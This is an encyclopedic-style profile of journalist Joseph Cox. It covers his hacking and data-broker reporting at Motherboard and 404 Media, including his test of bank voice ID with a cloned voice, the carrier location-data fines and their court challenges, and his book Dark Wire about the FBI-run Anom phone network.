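# Joseph Cox: from Motherboard to 404 Media

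## Early career and the hacking beat at Motherboard

Joseph Cox is an investigative journalist who covers hackers, organised crime, privacy and surveillance. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University lists him as the author of *Dark Wire*, a book about a phone company for criminals that the FBI secretly ran, and a co-founder of the technology news outlet 404 Media. His reporting on the sale of phone locations led to government investigations in the United States. He published most of the work that made his name in Motherboard.

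Motherboard was Vice Media's technology and science site. It covered hacking, disinformation and surveillance alongside general science and internet culture, and it ran a cybersecurity podcast called CYBER. Cox worked there with Jason Koebler, Samantha Cole and Emanuel Maiberg, and started 404 Media with them after leaving Vice in 2023.

### From the dark web to a staff job

Cox began as a freelancer writing about the dark web, the part of the internet reachable only with special software such as the Tor browser, which hides a user's address. It is unclear when he started, but by June 2014 the American libertarian magazine Reason (2014) was quoting an interview by "Joseph Cox of Vice" with Doctor X, a physician who answered drug users' questions for free on Silk Road, one of the earliest online drug markets. Doctor X had received 600 questions in the first three months.

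That autumn, the European Union's drugs agency, the EMCDDA, gathered experts in Lisbon for a meeting on the same markets. The book that followed, *The internet and drug markets* (2016), has two chapters by Cox, one on bitcoin and encryption and one on the ratings and feedback that buyers use to judge sellers they will never meet.

In December 2016 the congress programme of the CCC, a German hacker association, listed Cox as an investigative journalist for Motherboard, with a talk on how police forces use malware across borders. He then worked for The Daily Beast, an American news site. His author page there gives no start date, but its stories run from December 2017 to January 2018 and include one about users on US Senate and Navy networks who visited a site for stolen nude photographs. By 19 April 2018, when he spoke at the RSA Conference, a large security industry event, he was back at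 Motherboard as a staff writer.

Sources differ on Cox's title, and Vice's own pages are inconsistent. The Click's *For Journalists, Using Hacked and Surveillance Data Creates Tough Ethical Decisions* (2021) called him a senior staff writer, but a Motherboard podcast page from May 2022 listed him as "Motherboard Staff Writer". Motherboard used "senior staff writer" in February 2023, which was probably his title when he left. His publisher, Hachette Book Group, describes him as "award-winning" without naming an award, so the description isn't evidence that his hacking or moderation stories won a prize.

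### Criminal sources and stolen data

A data breach is the theft or exposure of an organisation's records, and the thief is often the best person to tell a reporter about it. According to Cox's speaker biography for BSidesLV, a security conference in Las Vegas, "Most of his sources for data breach stories are criminal hackers." The stories it lists include the theft of 60 million account details from Dropbox, the file storage company, and of tens of thousands of personal details from the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security.

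Cox's Motherboard articles included a note with his contact details on encrypted messaging services so that sources could reach him safely. Later versions advised readers to write from a phone or computer that did not belong to their employer.

Reporters then have to check whether the data is real, because hackers recycle old thefts and invent new ones. Dissent (2014) warned in *How to spot a fake online data dump* that a false claim can harm a company, and gave the example of Dropbox, which had been in the news earlier that year over a hack that never took place. The policy at Dissent's blog was to ask the organisation about a claimed breach before publishing, even though this delayed the story. Cox later reported on a real theft from Dropbox, so the company's name alone could not show whether a claim was true.

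Reporters can also question the hacker. At a session of IRE, the American association of investigative reporters, the journalist Kevin Collier advised colleagues to ask for technical details of how the hacker got the data, and to take the answer to an expert if they could not judge it themselves. These checks take time, and competition leaves reporters less of it. Lorenzo Franceschi-Bicchierai, who covered hacking at Motherboard with Cox, told the journal Limn that reporters sometimes assume documents are correct and publish before checking them. He preferred exclusives, which leave time for checking, but saw one advantage in public leaks because many experts can examine the data at once. When a group called the Shadow Brokers released its data, much of the security profession spent the day going through it.

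Hackers can have malicious reasons for giving reporters genuine files. The hacker or group known as The Dark Overlord stole records from medical centres and companies, demanded money, and sent material to reporters so that press coverage would add to the pressure. Motherboard's *How to Report on a Hack Without Becoming a Puppet*, written for a conference panel in May 2017, describes how, after one such theft from a medical centre, the hackers urged reporters to contact and name well-known athletes who were patients there. Motherboard saw very little public interest in doing so, and held that a reporter could cover the breach and explain its significance without the names. At one point the group stopped talking to Motherboard, and weeks later someone from the group indicated that the articles had not been sensational enough.

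That complaint is decent evidence that the restraint reduced the hackers' leverage, though an article about a breach still puts some pressure on the clinic even when no patient appears in it.

In *Hackers, Journalists and the Ethical Swamp*, the British investigative journalist Geoff White raised the general objection that exposing a source may be unethical, while keeping the source anonymous may let a malicious person use the reporter and escape blame. The standard example is Guccifer 2.0, who passed Democratic Party documents to journalists during the 2016 US election and turned out to be a persona created by Russian intelligence.

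Motherboard responded in 2017 by making the hacker's motive part of the story. If a hacker is releasing data to collect a ransom or sway a vote, readers should learn that, and it may matter as much as the breach. In a recorded panel, Cox, Hoppenstedt and Rid discussed how journalists verify stolen data and how far a hacker's motives should influence a story. Cox gave a more practical answer in 2021, when he told The Click that Motherboard did not want to "amplify any sources of data that could lead to harassment or cybercrime", so an article might mention an "underground forum" without naming it. He added that he would pay for data only when the purchase was itself part of the public interest story.

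These rules protect the people in the files better than they protect the reporter from being used. Cox can leave out a name or a forum, but disclosing a source's motive helps only if he has identified it correctly, and a state agency posing as a lone hacker will try to mislead him. He has shown no wish to stop using such sources. In a 2024 interview with the podcast Longform, he said that one day "maybe I won't be able to spend all day talking to drug traffickers", and that he meant to pursue the story while he could.

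### Facebook's moderation rules

Leaks from inside a company raise fewer of these worries, and one of them led to the most contested claim about Cox's influence. In April 2018, Facebook released an outline of its rules for posts. Its moderators worked from far more detailed training documents, and Cox obtained a set.

By 25 May 2018 other outlets had covered his first story, including Engadget in *Leaked Facebook documents show its shifting hate speech policies* (2018). The documents dated from the months after the far-right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, in August 2017, where a white supremacist drove a car into a crowd and killed a woman. In slides added in January 2018, Facebook told moderators to remove praise or support for white supremacy but to allow it for white nationalism and white separatism. According to Motherboard, Facebook reasoned that nationalism "doesn't seem to be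 always associated with racism (at least not explicitly)". Facebook conceded in the same training material that some white nationalists avoid the word "supremacy" because it sounds bad.

Within days Cox published a long selection of the slides. In *These Are Facebook's Policies for Moderating White Supremacy and Hate*, he explained that Motherboard had rebuilt each slide instead of posting the original, keeping the wording but removing identifying details. He cautioned that the slides did not necessarily fully explain how a moderator should handle every case, and mentioned videos in which trainers repeated certain points when the audience asked questions. On 1 June a Facebook spokesperson confirmed the central finding, that the site allowed white nationalist content, as Shugerman (2018) reported for the Independent in *White nationalists welcome on Facebook, according to leaked internal policies*.

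Cox and Koebler followed this on 23 August 2018 with a long feature in Vice, *The Impossible Job*. They had read hundreds of pages of training documents and internal emails, spoken to moderators and to past and present policy staff, and interviewed more than half a dozen senior employees at Facebook's headquarters. In June they sat in on one of the twice-monthly meetings where the company sets its rules, on condition that they did not report the decisions.

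About 7,500 Facebook moderators were reviewing more than ten million posts a week, with a target of fewer than one error in a hundred. Even at that rate, the reporters noted, Facebook was making tens of thousands of mistakes a day. The company tried to turn every judgement into a series of yes-or-no questions, so that a reviewer in Dublin and one in California would reach the same result. Software found 96 per cent of the nudity and sexual activity that Facebook removed, but only 38 per cent of the hate speech. The reporters were critical, but they took the difficulty of the job seriously enough that Facebook linked to their article from its own site. Facebook's *Billions of Posts, Hundreds of Languages* (2018) called the article a "detailed picture" of how the company makes and enforces its policies.

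On 27 March 2019, Facebook announced a ban on praise and support for white nationalism and white separatism. The Washington Times (2019) noted that Motherboard had the news first. A later speaker biography for BSidesLV makes the much stronger claim that Cox's series "caused the world's biggest social network to ban white nationalism".

Facebook's *Standing Against Hate* (2019) instead attributed the change to three months of conversations with civil society groups and academics, and did not mention Motherboard. The US-based Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law pointed to its own nine months of advocacy, which included repeated meetings with the company and a critical letter that September. The announcement also came less than two weeks after a white supremacist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, which suggests that the attack influenced the decision too.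 Keegan Hankes, an analyst at the Southern Poverty Law Center, which tracks hate groups, told Motherboard that Facebook seemed to respond seriously only "when there's a tragedy".

If Facebook's account is right, its consultations began around December 2018, so Christchurch may have hastened the decision but did not start the process. The nine months cited by the Lawyers' Committee go back to about June 2018, just after Cox published the slides, and the committee's statement describes that publication before it describes the campaign. Campaigners could hardly have fought the rule without seeing it in writing, and Kozlowska (2019), in *Facebook now bans white nationalism and separatism, not just white supremacy*, traced public knowledge of the distinction to the documents leaked to Motherboard.

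The series was probably a necessary step toward Facebook's policy change, but it is too strong to say it caused the change, because Facebook kept the policy for ten months after the first story and people other than Cox did the lobbying in between. There is a stronger case that his reporting led to a smaller change. A source inside the discussions told Motherboard that after the 2018 stories Facebook rewrote its internal documents to forbid "racial supremacy" in general. A spokesperson confirmed the edit, but the rules still allowed white nationalism.

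### Synthetic voices

Cox came to artificial intelligence through his reporting on crime. He wrote in 404 Media's *Behind the Blog* that whenever a new technology launches, he thinks of ways people might abuse it. As an example, he cited a February 2023 story for which he ran a test on his own bank account.

Several banks let customers identify themselves over the phone by voice. Lloyds Bank, in Britain, told customers that their voice was, like a fingerprint, unique to them. For Motherboard's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice*, Cox cloned his own voice with a free service from ElevenLabs and played the synthetic voice to the bank's automated line. The system rejected it several times before accepting it. The only other check was his date of birth, after which he could hear his balance and a list of recent transactions and transfers.

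Cox did this only with his own account at one bank, and he did not show that criminals were doing it. A fraudster would still need the account holder's date of birth. Drawing on his older beat, Cox pointed out that data breaches and data brokers have made dates of birth easy to find.

Lloyds replied that Voice ID was optional, that it was safer than the older method of asking customers for things they know, and that it had cut phone banking fraud significantly. The bank said it knew of the threat from synthetic voices but had not seen one used to defraud its customers. Three American banks with similar systems, TD Bank, Chase and Wells Fargo, did not answer. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, warned after seeing Cox's video that companies would "be held accountable for shoddy practices", but announced no action. Rachel Tobac, who runs a security firm, wanted organisations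 to drop voice checks as soon as possible. Cox thought most customers were probably better off keeping them, because synthetic-voice fraud was still rare and the checks guard against more common kinds. He thought the balance might be different for public figures with hours of clear recordings online.

*Incident 485* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists Cox as the person who deployed the system and Lloyds as the party harmed, although the test was a reporter's experiment on his own money.

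Two months later, in April 2023, Cox reported on a case with real victims. In Motherboard's *A Computer Generated Swatting Service Is Causing Havoc Across America*, he traced a string of swatting calls to an account called Torswats on the messaging app Telegram. Swatting means making a hoax emergency call so that armed police rush to someone's home or school, and it has led to at least one death. Torswats charged $75 to close a school and $50 to have police handcuff a victim and search the house, with a discount for returning customers. The caller used a synthetic voice and could answer an operator's questions almost in real time. Cox could not establish whether AI or older speech software had produced the voice.

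Torswats had posted at least 35 recordings as advertising, and so had reason to exaggerate. Cox listened to dozens of calls and compared them with local news reports, which described lockdowns and searches but did not mention Torswats or a computer voice. Where there was no report, he identified the target from the address given in the call. Police in Dubuque, Iowa, then confirmed that an automated voice had made the bomb threats against Hempstead High School, which went into lockdown that February while officers searched it and found nothing. The story's larger estimate, of potentially hundreds of threats, is weaker because it relies on the recordings' file numbers, which ran up to 170 and were assigned by Torswats.

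When the story ran, prosecutors had already charged a 16-year-old who allegedly ordered the Hempstead threats, but the seller was still at large. The FBI's Seattle office said it knew of the case, and Dubuque police said that office was working on part of the investigation. After publication, Torswats deleted the recordings and announced a break of at least a month. In April 2024, a Minnesota Senate committee considering a swatting bill received an article from The Week (2024) that listed Torswats' prices under the heading "A teenage swatting kingpin?"

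## Reporting on the sale of phone locations and other personal data

Cox had been investigating data brokers for at least four years when he pointed out in 2023 that they had made dates of birth easy to find. Data brokers collect or buy personal data and sell it, usually without the knowledge of the people it describes. Cox's best-known stories about them concern location aggregators, brokers that buy access to phone locations from mobile carriers and resell it to other firms.

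A carrier learns where a phone is by running its network. The Supreme Court explained in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026) that a phone has to connect regularly to the nearest cell site, and the carrier knows where its sites are, so it can be fairly sure where each customer is. Apps get the location from the phone itself, usually through its GPS chip, after the owner gives permission. Some app makers then pass it to data brokers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American carriers, requires them to get a customer's express consent before sharing this kind of information, but its rule does not cover apps.

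### The $300 phone

The New York Times and Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, exposed abuse of the carriers' location data in May 2018. Securus, a company that provided phone services to prisons, also let police officers look up the location of phones. Officers had to upload a warrant or similar authorization, but a Missouri sheriff got locations by uploading irrelevant documents. The carriers promised to protect their customers better, and in June T-Mobile's chief executive, John Legere, pledged not to sell customers' locations to "shady middlemen".

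Seven months later, Cox showed that the trade had continued. His source worked in the American bail industry, where companies guarantee that a defendant will appear in court and use bounty hunters to find those who don't. In *I Gave a Bounty Hunter $300. Then He Located Our Phone* (2019), Cox described giving a bounty hunter the number of a T-Mobile phone whose user had agreed to the test. The search involved no hacking tools. The hunter sent the number to a contact, who replied with a Google Maps screenshot showing a blue circle over part of Queens, New York. The screenshot listed an accuracy of 0.3 miles (just under 500 metres), and the phone was a couple of blocks from the spot shown.

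The location had passed through a chain of companies. T-Mobile sold access to an aggregator called Zumigo, and Zumigo sold it to Microbilt, whose other customers included landlords and car dealers. Motherboard posed as a potential customer and received Microbilt's price list, which gives the first known prices in the chain. Finding a phone cost as little as $4.95, and real-time updates cost about $12.95. The request for the test phone reached Microbilt through a private bail bond company. The middleman charged $300, about sixty times the lowest list price, and the bounty hunter passed the result to Cox's source, who gave it to Motherboard. Cox counted six parties with potential access to the phone's location.

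No company in the chain asked the phone's user for permission, and the test phone received no warning. T-Mobile's contracts left getting consent to the company that finally used the location, and the FCC later found, in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) against the carrier, that T-Mobile did not verify consent itself before providing access. T-Mobile accepted consent given by replying to a text message or interacting with a website, as well as implied consent, such as when a stranded driver asks for roadside help.

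Microbilt called the lookup an abuse by a "rogue individual" who had lied about its purpose, and cut off the customer. Zumigo argued that no company could detect a rogue customer who asks for the location of his own phone with the required consent.

This criticism has some merit, because Cox had put money into the black market he was exposing and, since the phone's user had agreed to the test, had not found a real victim. But the user had given that consent to Motherboard, and none of the companies had seen it, so they would have handed over the location of someone who had refused. Motherboard said it paid to verify that the trade existed, which fits the public-interest rule for buying data that Cox later described to The Click.

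### Hundreds of bounty hunters

A single purchase could not show how common the practice was, and the carriers dismissed it as a fringe case. In February 2019 Cox responded with internal documents from CerCareOne, a defunct company that had sold phone locations until 2017. About 250 bounty hunters and related businesses had used it, according to the passage quoted in *Hundreds of Bounty Hunters Had Access to AT&T, T-Mobile, and Sprint* (2019) on the technology blog Daring Fireball. One bail bond firm had made more than 18,000 requests. The documents also listed the phone numbers customers had looked up.

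Fierce Network's *Cellphone location data from T-Mobile, AT&T and Sprint was sold* traced the data from the carriers to an aggregator called Locaid, which later became LocationSmart, and from there to CerCareOne. The Daily Beast reported that CerCareOne charged up to $1,100 per phone and made customers promise to keep the service secret. Some of its data came from assisted GPS, which combines a phone's GPS chip with information from the carrier's network and helps emergency services find people who call 911. This data was far more precise than the circle over Queens and could place someone inside a building.

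The FCC found that a third party had already warned T-Mobile about this kind of customer in about July 2017, saying that a company was using a disguised web address to sell phone tracking to bail bond firms without the users' permission. T-Mobile identified the company as LocateUrCell, which it had approved only to help customers find their own missing phones. LocateUrCell got its data through LocationSmart. This history is hard to reconcile with the carriers' claim that Cox had found an isolated abuse.

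The stories quickly affected the trade. Two days after the first one, AT&T announced that it would stop selling locations to all third parties. Fortune (2019) reported that it would do this by March, even where the service helped people whose cars had broken down. T-Mobile closed its programme on 8 February. Sprint at first dropped only Zumigo, but later said it would stop all sales by the end of May. T-Mobile had told Cox before publication that it had nearly finished ending its contracts with aggregators, so he may only have sped up its withdrawal.

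After the carriers cut off access, Cox found that private investigators and bounty hunters appeared to be scamming one another by charging hundreds of dollars for inaccurate locations. This suggested that the supply had shrunk.

### Data from apps and browsers

Cox also investigated companies that collected data through software on people's devices. In January 2020 Motherboard and the technology magazine PCMag published a joint investigation of Avast, a Czech maker of free antivirus software. Avast collected its users' browsing histories and sold them through a subsidiary, Jumpshot. It removed names, but the records kept a device identifier and the exact time of each click, so an online shop could identify a customer by matching a purchase to its own records. Avast closed Jumpshot within days. In February 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, announced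 a settlement requiring Avast to pay $16.5 million and stop selling browsing data for advertising.

In November 2020 Cox reported that the US military was buying location data from ordinary apps. One supplier, X-Mode, paid app makers to include its tracking code. X-Mode collected locations from Muslim Pro, a prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, and sold data to defence contractors, and through them to the military. Muslim Pro ended the arrangement, and that December Apple and Google told developers to remove X-Mode's code from their apps. In January 2024 the FTC announced an order barring X-Mode and its successor, Outlogic, from selling data about visits to sensitive places such as medical clinics and places of worship.

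For a third story, in May 2022, Cox again paid for the evidence. A leaked draft opinion had just shown that the Supreme Court was preparing to end the constitutional right to abortion. Cox paid a broker called SafeGraph just over $160 for a week of data on visits to more than 600 Planned Parenthood clinics, some of which provide abortions. The data described groups of visitors, including roughly where they had come from and how long they stayed. It did not name anyone, but data on a small group can still help someone identify a person in it. SafeGraph stopped selling data on family planning clinics within days.

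In its biography of Cox, 404 Media credits him with shutting down data brokers and stopping sales of location data linked to abortion clinics. Avast and SafeGraph acted quickly, which supports both claims, at least for these two companies. The biography's largest claim, that his investigations "triggered hundreds of millions of dollars worth of fines against major telecoms", is harder to defend.

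### The FCC's fines and the court cases

On 29 April 2024 the FCC (2024) fined the four largest carriers for sharing access to customers' locations without consent or reasonable safeguards. The carriers paid the fines and challenged them in court. T-Mobile and Sprint, which had merged by then, did so together.

| Carrier | Fine | Appeals court, 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
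| T-Mobile | $80.08 million | D.C. Circuit upheld the fine | Supreme Court refused to let it pursue a refund |
| Sprint | $12.24 million | D.C. Circuit upheld the fine | Same outcome as T-Mobile |
| AT&T | $57.27 million | Fifth Circuit struck down the fine | Supreme Court reversed that ruling; refund claim pending |
| Verizon | $46.9 million | Second Circuit upheld the fine | Supreme Court affirmed the ruling and refused a rehearing |

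The carriers blamed the companies further down the chain for failing to get consent, as the security training institute SANS noted in *Wireless Carriers Fined for Selling Customer Location Data* (2024). The FCC replied that the law does not let a carrier hand this duty to someone else. Bloomberg Law reported in *T-Mobile, Sprint Can’t Shake $92 Million Location Data Fine* (2025) that T-Mobile and Sprint did not deny that third parties had failed to get consent, or that the two carriers had kept selling locations for some time without new safeguards. They argued that they had not broken the law. Verizon said that it had ended its programme more than five years earlier and that the FCC was wrong on the facts and the law.

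The Communications Act protects information about the "location" of a telecommunications service if the carrier has it only because someone is its customer. The carriers argued, among other things, that this did not include the location of a device. The D.C. Circuit and the Second Circuit both disagreed.

The other argument, about juries, split the courts. The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution preserves the right to a jury in many civil cases, and in 2024 the Supreme Court had ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose penalties for fraud through its in-house process. In April 2025 the Fifth Circuit applied that reasoning to AT&T and threw out its fine, because the FCC had found the facts and set the punishment without a jury. The other two appeals courts noted that a carrier could refuse to pay, in which case the government would have to sue and the carrier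 would get a jury trial.

The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC on 4 June 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that an FCC fine does not oblige anyone to pay. The agency cannot seize a company's assets, charge interest, or hold an unpaid fine against the company in other proceedings. The Justice Department may sue within five years, but it then has to prove the whole case without relying on the FCC's findings. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) suggested that companies may now be more willing to refuse payment and wait for a trial.

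The carriers had already paid fines that the court now described as optional, and they wanted their money back. The FCC's orders had told AT&T and Verizon that payment "shall be made" within thirty days, and the carriers said this had misled them. Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented, agreed with the majority about the right to a jury but would have given the two companies another chance to contest their fines. The majority expressed no view on refunds.

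The Supreme Court denied Verizon's request to reconsider on 17 August, as Fox Business reported in *Supreme Court rejects Verizon effort to get $46.9M FCC fine refund*. It denied a similar request from T-Mobile, for $92 million, on 7 December, according to Neenan (2026) in *Supreme Court Denies T-Mobile Request to Pursue FCC Fine Refund*. AT&T has the best remaining chance of a refund, because the Supreme Court sent its case back to the Fifth Circuit, which will hear arguments on 2 February 2027. The FCC opposes that refund too. As Neenan (2026) noted in *FCC Not Interested in $57 Million Refund for AT&T*, the agency is now defending a fine that its chairman, Brendan Carr, opposed as a commissioner.

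### How much credit Cox can claim

The four fines total about $196 million, so "hundreds of millions" is a slight exaggeration. The FCC proposed just over $200 million in February 2020 but later reduced the penalties for T-Mobile and Verizon.

The FCC's investigation was under way before Cox published his story about the $300 phone, so the story did not trigger it. T-Mobile had answered the agency's formal questions on 30 November 2018, more than five weeks earlier. The investigation followed the work of The New York Times and Wyden. The FCC traced it to public reports about Securus and the Missouri sheriff, and credited Wyden with first highlighting the case in a 2018 letter. It did not mention Cox when it announced the fines.

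Cox's test strengthened the FCC's case by providing evidence that the carriers' safeguards were still failing eight months after the Securus story. The FCC fined the carriers largely because they kept selling access to location data after that story had shown that the safeguards did not work. When T-Mobile and Sprint appealed, the FCC's *Brief for Respondents* (2025) cited Cox's article by name, alongside the Times story, and included a part on how the carriers responded to the "Securus and MicroBilt News". But the lookup he bought was a small part of what the FCC punished. The agency counted each company with access to the data as a separate violation, and T-Mobile alone had sold access, directly or indirectly, to 75.

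Of the four carriers' fines, Verizon's has the weakest connection to Cox's reporting. His middleman was unable or unwilling to locate a Verizon phone, and the February documents concerned the other three carriers.

His reporting also gave politicians and campaigners a reason to press the FCC, which seemed slow to act. After the January story, fifteen senators called on the FCC and the FTC to investigate. After the February story, an FCC commissioner complained to Motherboard that press reports had been appearing since the previous May and that the agency had still not provided the letters of inquiry she had requested. That April, another commissioner, Geoffrey Starks, wrote an article for The New York Times called "Why It's So Easy for a Bounty Hunter to Find You". Free Press, the Open Technology Institute and a privacy centre at Georgetown University's law school filed a joint complaint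 with the FCC. Vice attributed the complaint to "multiple Motherboard and New York Times investigations", which divides the credit more fairly than Cox's biography does.

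## Dark Wire and the phone company run by the FBI

Drug traffickers were buying phones that the police supposedly could not track or read. Cox told Semafor (2024) that he had covered the companies selling these phones since 2016. *Dark Wire* is about one such company, Anom, which the FBI ran.

### What an encrypted phone company sells

An encrypted phone company takes an ordinary handset, adds its own messaging software and removes parts that could expose the owner. Phantom Secure, a Canadian firm founded in 2008, took the GPS, microphone and camera out of BlackBerry phones, so customers could only send encrypted emails. It routed its data through Panama and Hong Kong, and would wipe a phone remotely at a customer's request. Encrochat, which was popular with gangs in Europe, sold Android phones with two operating systems, one of which looked like an ordinary phone's. Both companies charged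 thousands of dollars a year.

Free apps such as Signal and WhatsApp also use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and recipient should be able to read a message. Cox told Semafor that in the court records he reads, police complain that they can't read Signal messages. So criminals must have been paying for something besides encryption.

Criminals bought encrypted phones partly because they needed the same brand as their partners. As Cox explained in Vice's *How Police Secretly Took Over a Global Phone Network for Organized Crime*, Encrochat blocked rival companies' phones from its network, so a dealer with the wrong brand missed important conversations. For Vice's *The Network*, he obtained an FBI document on how Phantom Secure got started in Australia, where large drug traffickers required anyone who wanted to do business with them to carry a Phantom phone. The companies also offered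 customer service, and Phantom had a policy of not collecting clients' names. In 2014 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that the country's agencies could not monitor the phones. Phantom's founder, Vincent Ramos, told an employee that this was the best verification the company could get.

Those two Motherboard features from 2020 were the groundwork for the book. The Encrochat story, published in July, described how French police had put malware on the phones to read messages before they were encrypted. European agencies collected more than a hundred million messages this way. Cox got documents from sources in and around the criminal world, and told part of the story through a British dealer who could not understand why the police kept arresting his associates.

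The Phantom Secure story followed in October. Cox spoke to more than half a dozen people, including distributors and members of Ramos's family. Many of them thought Ramos was naive and negligent, but Cox concluded that he had come to serve criminals knowingly. The FBI arrested Ramos in 2018 and tried to persuade him to add a backdoor, but he refused. He later received a nine-year prison sentence. One of his customers was Owen Hanson, a former college football player who became an international cocaine trafficker. *Dark Wire* opens with Hanson (Kirkus Reviews, 2024).

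### How the FBI came to control Anom

Anom began with a phone seller whom Cox calls Afgoo. Cox withholds the seller's real name because criminal groups probably want Afgoo dead. Afgoo decided to start his own company shortly before the FBI closed Phantom Secure. Cox told the podcast Darknet Diaries that Afgoo's lawyer then offered Anom to the authorities in exchange for leniency if Afgoo ever faced charges. The US government also paid Afgoo about $120,000, plus $60,000 for travel.

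American University's *Operation Trojan Shield* gives the FBI more of the initiative. In that account, agents recruited a Phantom Secure employee as an informant and set up a new company with the informant as its public face. The two versions agree that the FBI had control before Anom had many customers. French police, by contrast, broke into Encrochat when it was already a large network.

The FBI then had to run a technology business, which meant paying for servers and handsets and providing customer support and new features. The chat app was hidden behind a working calculator and opened when the user typed a code. It could also disguise voices in recorded messages. Freelance programmers wrote the software without knowing who it was for. To explain why the app kept copies of messages, Afgoo told them that the customers were companies that needed to archive their employees' messages, as banks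 often do.

The first phones went to a former Phantom seller in Australia, apparently for free. US prosecutors later charged the seller. As the phones spread to Europe, stock ran so low that the FBI flew duffel bags full of Google Pixels across the Atlantic in a Gulfstream jet.

### From sender to investigator

The backdoor was a hidden contact that Anom added to every conversation. Each message went to its intended recipient and also to this "ghost" contact, like a blind carbon copy of an email.

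At first the FBI could not read the copies because it had no legal approval and might have needed a separate order for every phone. It got around this with the help of another country, which hosted the server that collected the messages. A court there approved the copying in October 2019, and the country sent the data to the FBI every Monday, Wednesday and Friday under a legal assistance agreement. The country, a member of the European Union, had asked the FBI to keep its role confidential. Court records referred to it only as a "third country", after the United States and Australia.

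Cox named Lithuania as the country where the phone data was stored in September 2023, in 404 Media's *Revealed*. He relied on one source, who had been briefed on the operation but had not worked on the American side of it. This was thin support, although the US government had listed the Lithuanian Criminal Police Bureau among its partners in 2021. Two years after Cox's report, European reporters obtained documents confirming his claim. According to LRT's *FBI-run encrypted phone data was stored on server in Lithuania* (2025), the server was in the northern city of Šiauliai, and a judge in Vilnius signed the court order on 3 October 2019.

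In *Inside a Kidnapping Planned on the FBI's Secret Chat App*, 404 Media's extract from the book, Cox describes a kidnapping near Sydney. At about three in the morning on 1 June 2021, a gang dragged Dillan Mancuso, a former biker, out of his father's house and took his Anom phone. They beat him in a warehouse, and one of them used the phone to photograph his injuries and send the picture to a contact. The kidnappers wanted thirty million in cash or drugs, and warned, "He goes in a hole by nightfall." The messages also reached the police. A heavily armed squad surrounded the warehouse, and the gang cut Mancuso free.

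The Australian Federal Police could read Australian messages almost immediately. Messages from most other places took longer, because Lithuanian officers first had to copy the server and send the data to the FBI. The kidnapping happened on a Tuesday, so the next delivery would normally have come on Wednesday, after the gang's deadline.

The FBI put the messages into Hola iBot, a system built by its own computer scientists. An agent could select a user and see that person's contacts as a web of circles. 404 Media's *Inside the FBI's Dashboard for Wiretapping the World* reported that the system also plotted people's movements on a map, although Anom had supposedly removed GPS from the phones. Hola iBot used AI, some of it from Amazon, to summarise conversations, and a summary could state bluntly that someone was discussing a cocaine deal. If a message contained a threat, the FBI passed it to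 police in the country concerned. German federal police could see messages connected to Germany after two or three days.

Anom grew faster as police shut down its competitors, Encrochat in July 2020 and Sky Global in March 2021. By June 2021 about 130 FBI agents were monitoring it but struggling to keep up. The Lithuanian court order was also about to expire, so the FBI and its partners ended the operation on 7 June with raids that began in Australia and moved west through Europe.

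The next day the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of California, in *FBI's Encrypted Phone Platform Infiltrated Hundreds of Criminal Syndicates*, gave these totals:

| Measure | Total announced on 8 June 2021 |
|---|---|
| Devices sold | more than 12,000, in over 100 countries |
| Messages catalogued | more than 27 million |
| Arrests | 800, over 500 of them in the final two days |
| Cocaine seized | more than 8 tons |
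| Marijuana seized | 22 tons |
| Methamphetamine and amphetamine seized | 2 tons |
| Firearms seized | 250 |
| Cash seized | more than $48 million |
| Threats to life averted or reduced | more than 150 |

### The book

PublicAffairs, an imprint of Hachette, published *Dark Wire* on 4 June 2024, while Cox was working at 404 Media. In June 2021 he had learned, along with the public, that the FBI ran Anom, and he spent three or four years on the book. He interviewed agents, prosecutors, phone sellers, criminals and some of the app's programmers. He read at least tens of thousands of Anom messages and walked through the rooms where the FBI had monitored them. He also slipped into a Vancouver conference for law enforcement only, where two of the agents gave a talk.

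The book reports much that the government did not announce in 2021. Prosecutors had publicised the threats that police dealt with, but Cox found that criminals had used Anom to plan at least one successful assassination. He also learned that some phones had reached the United States and that the FBI was not allowed to read their messages. The prosecutors on the case asked for permission, but the Justice Department office that approves wiretaps did not answer for months, and senior officials eventually blocked the request. The Australian police agreed to monitor the phones in the United States for threats to life.

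Cox kept reporting on Anom for 404 Media. In *Cocaine in Private Jets and Sex Toys*, he described leaked Justice Department documents that the FBI had used to persuade a judge to let the collection continue. The documents included the story of a trafficker who hid drugs in a racing sailboat and entered a tournament to blend in. The paperback of *Dark Wire* came out on 11 November 2025 with a new epilogue that updates the Anom case.

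### Was the operation justified?

The argument for the operation starts with Anom's customers. The US Attorney's Office said that every user had a criminal purpose, which would make the operation very different from spying on the general public. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) took a similar view. In a press release quoted by the German police union BDK, it reasoned that buying an Anom phone was suspicious in itself because the phones were expensive and sold only in criminal circles.

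This is probably true of most users, but prosecutors could not know that it was true of all of them. Mancuso sold encrypted phones, but his own Anom phone broke before he could plan any serious crime on it, and he had other Anom phones for a friend and his girlfriend. Cox also asks whether, if police may read everything on a network where 90 per cent of users are criminals, they may do the same where half are. In the book, the cryptographer Matthew Green raises the related problem of a network where half the criminals are traffickers and the rest are infringing the copyright on song lyrics.

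The case for the operation also depends on police having no better way to read the messages. Encrypted phones had frustrated the Australian police for more than a decade, and wiretaps were useless against them. But French police managed to read messages by hacking Encrochat, an existing phone company. Hacking raises its own privacy problems, since it also exposes every user, but it doesn't require the police to supply criminals with a service.

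The best defence against the charge that the FBI helped organised crime is that the criminals would have bought phones from somebody else. When Encrochat closed, its competitor Omerta immediately offered Encrochat's customers a 10 per cent discount. But the FBI did more than fill a gap in the market. It became better at the business than some real phone companies, by Cox's account, and it helped to shut down Sky Global, which sent more customers to Anom.

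The benefits were large, and Cox accepts that the FBI saved lives, but the figure of 150 threats leaves out those that agents missed or could not stop. The danger also grew with the number of messages. Preventing a murder could even create a new threat, because the gang would wonder how the police had known, suspect an informer and plan to kill that person.

Prosecutors also wanted to destroy criminals' trust in encrypted phones. This is a weaker argument for the operation, because a trafficker who no longer trusts the companies that sell them can switch to Signal for free, and the police would then be worse off.

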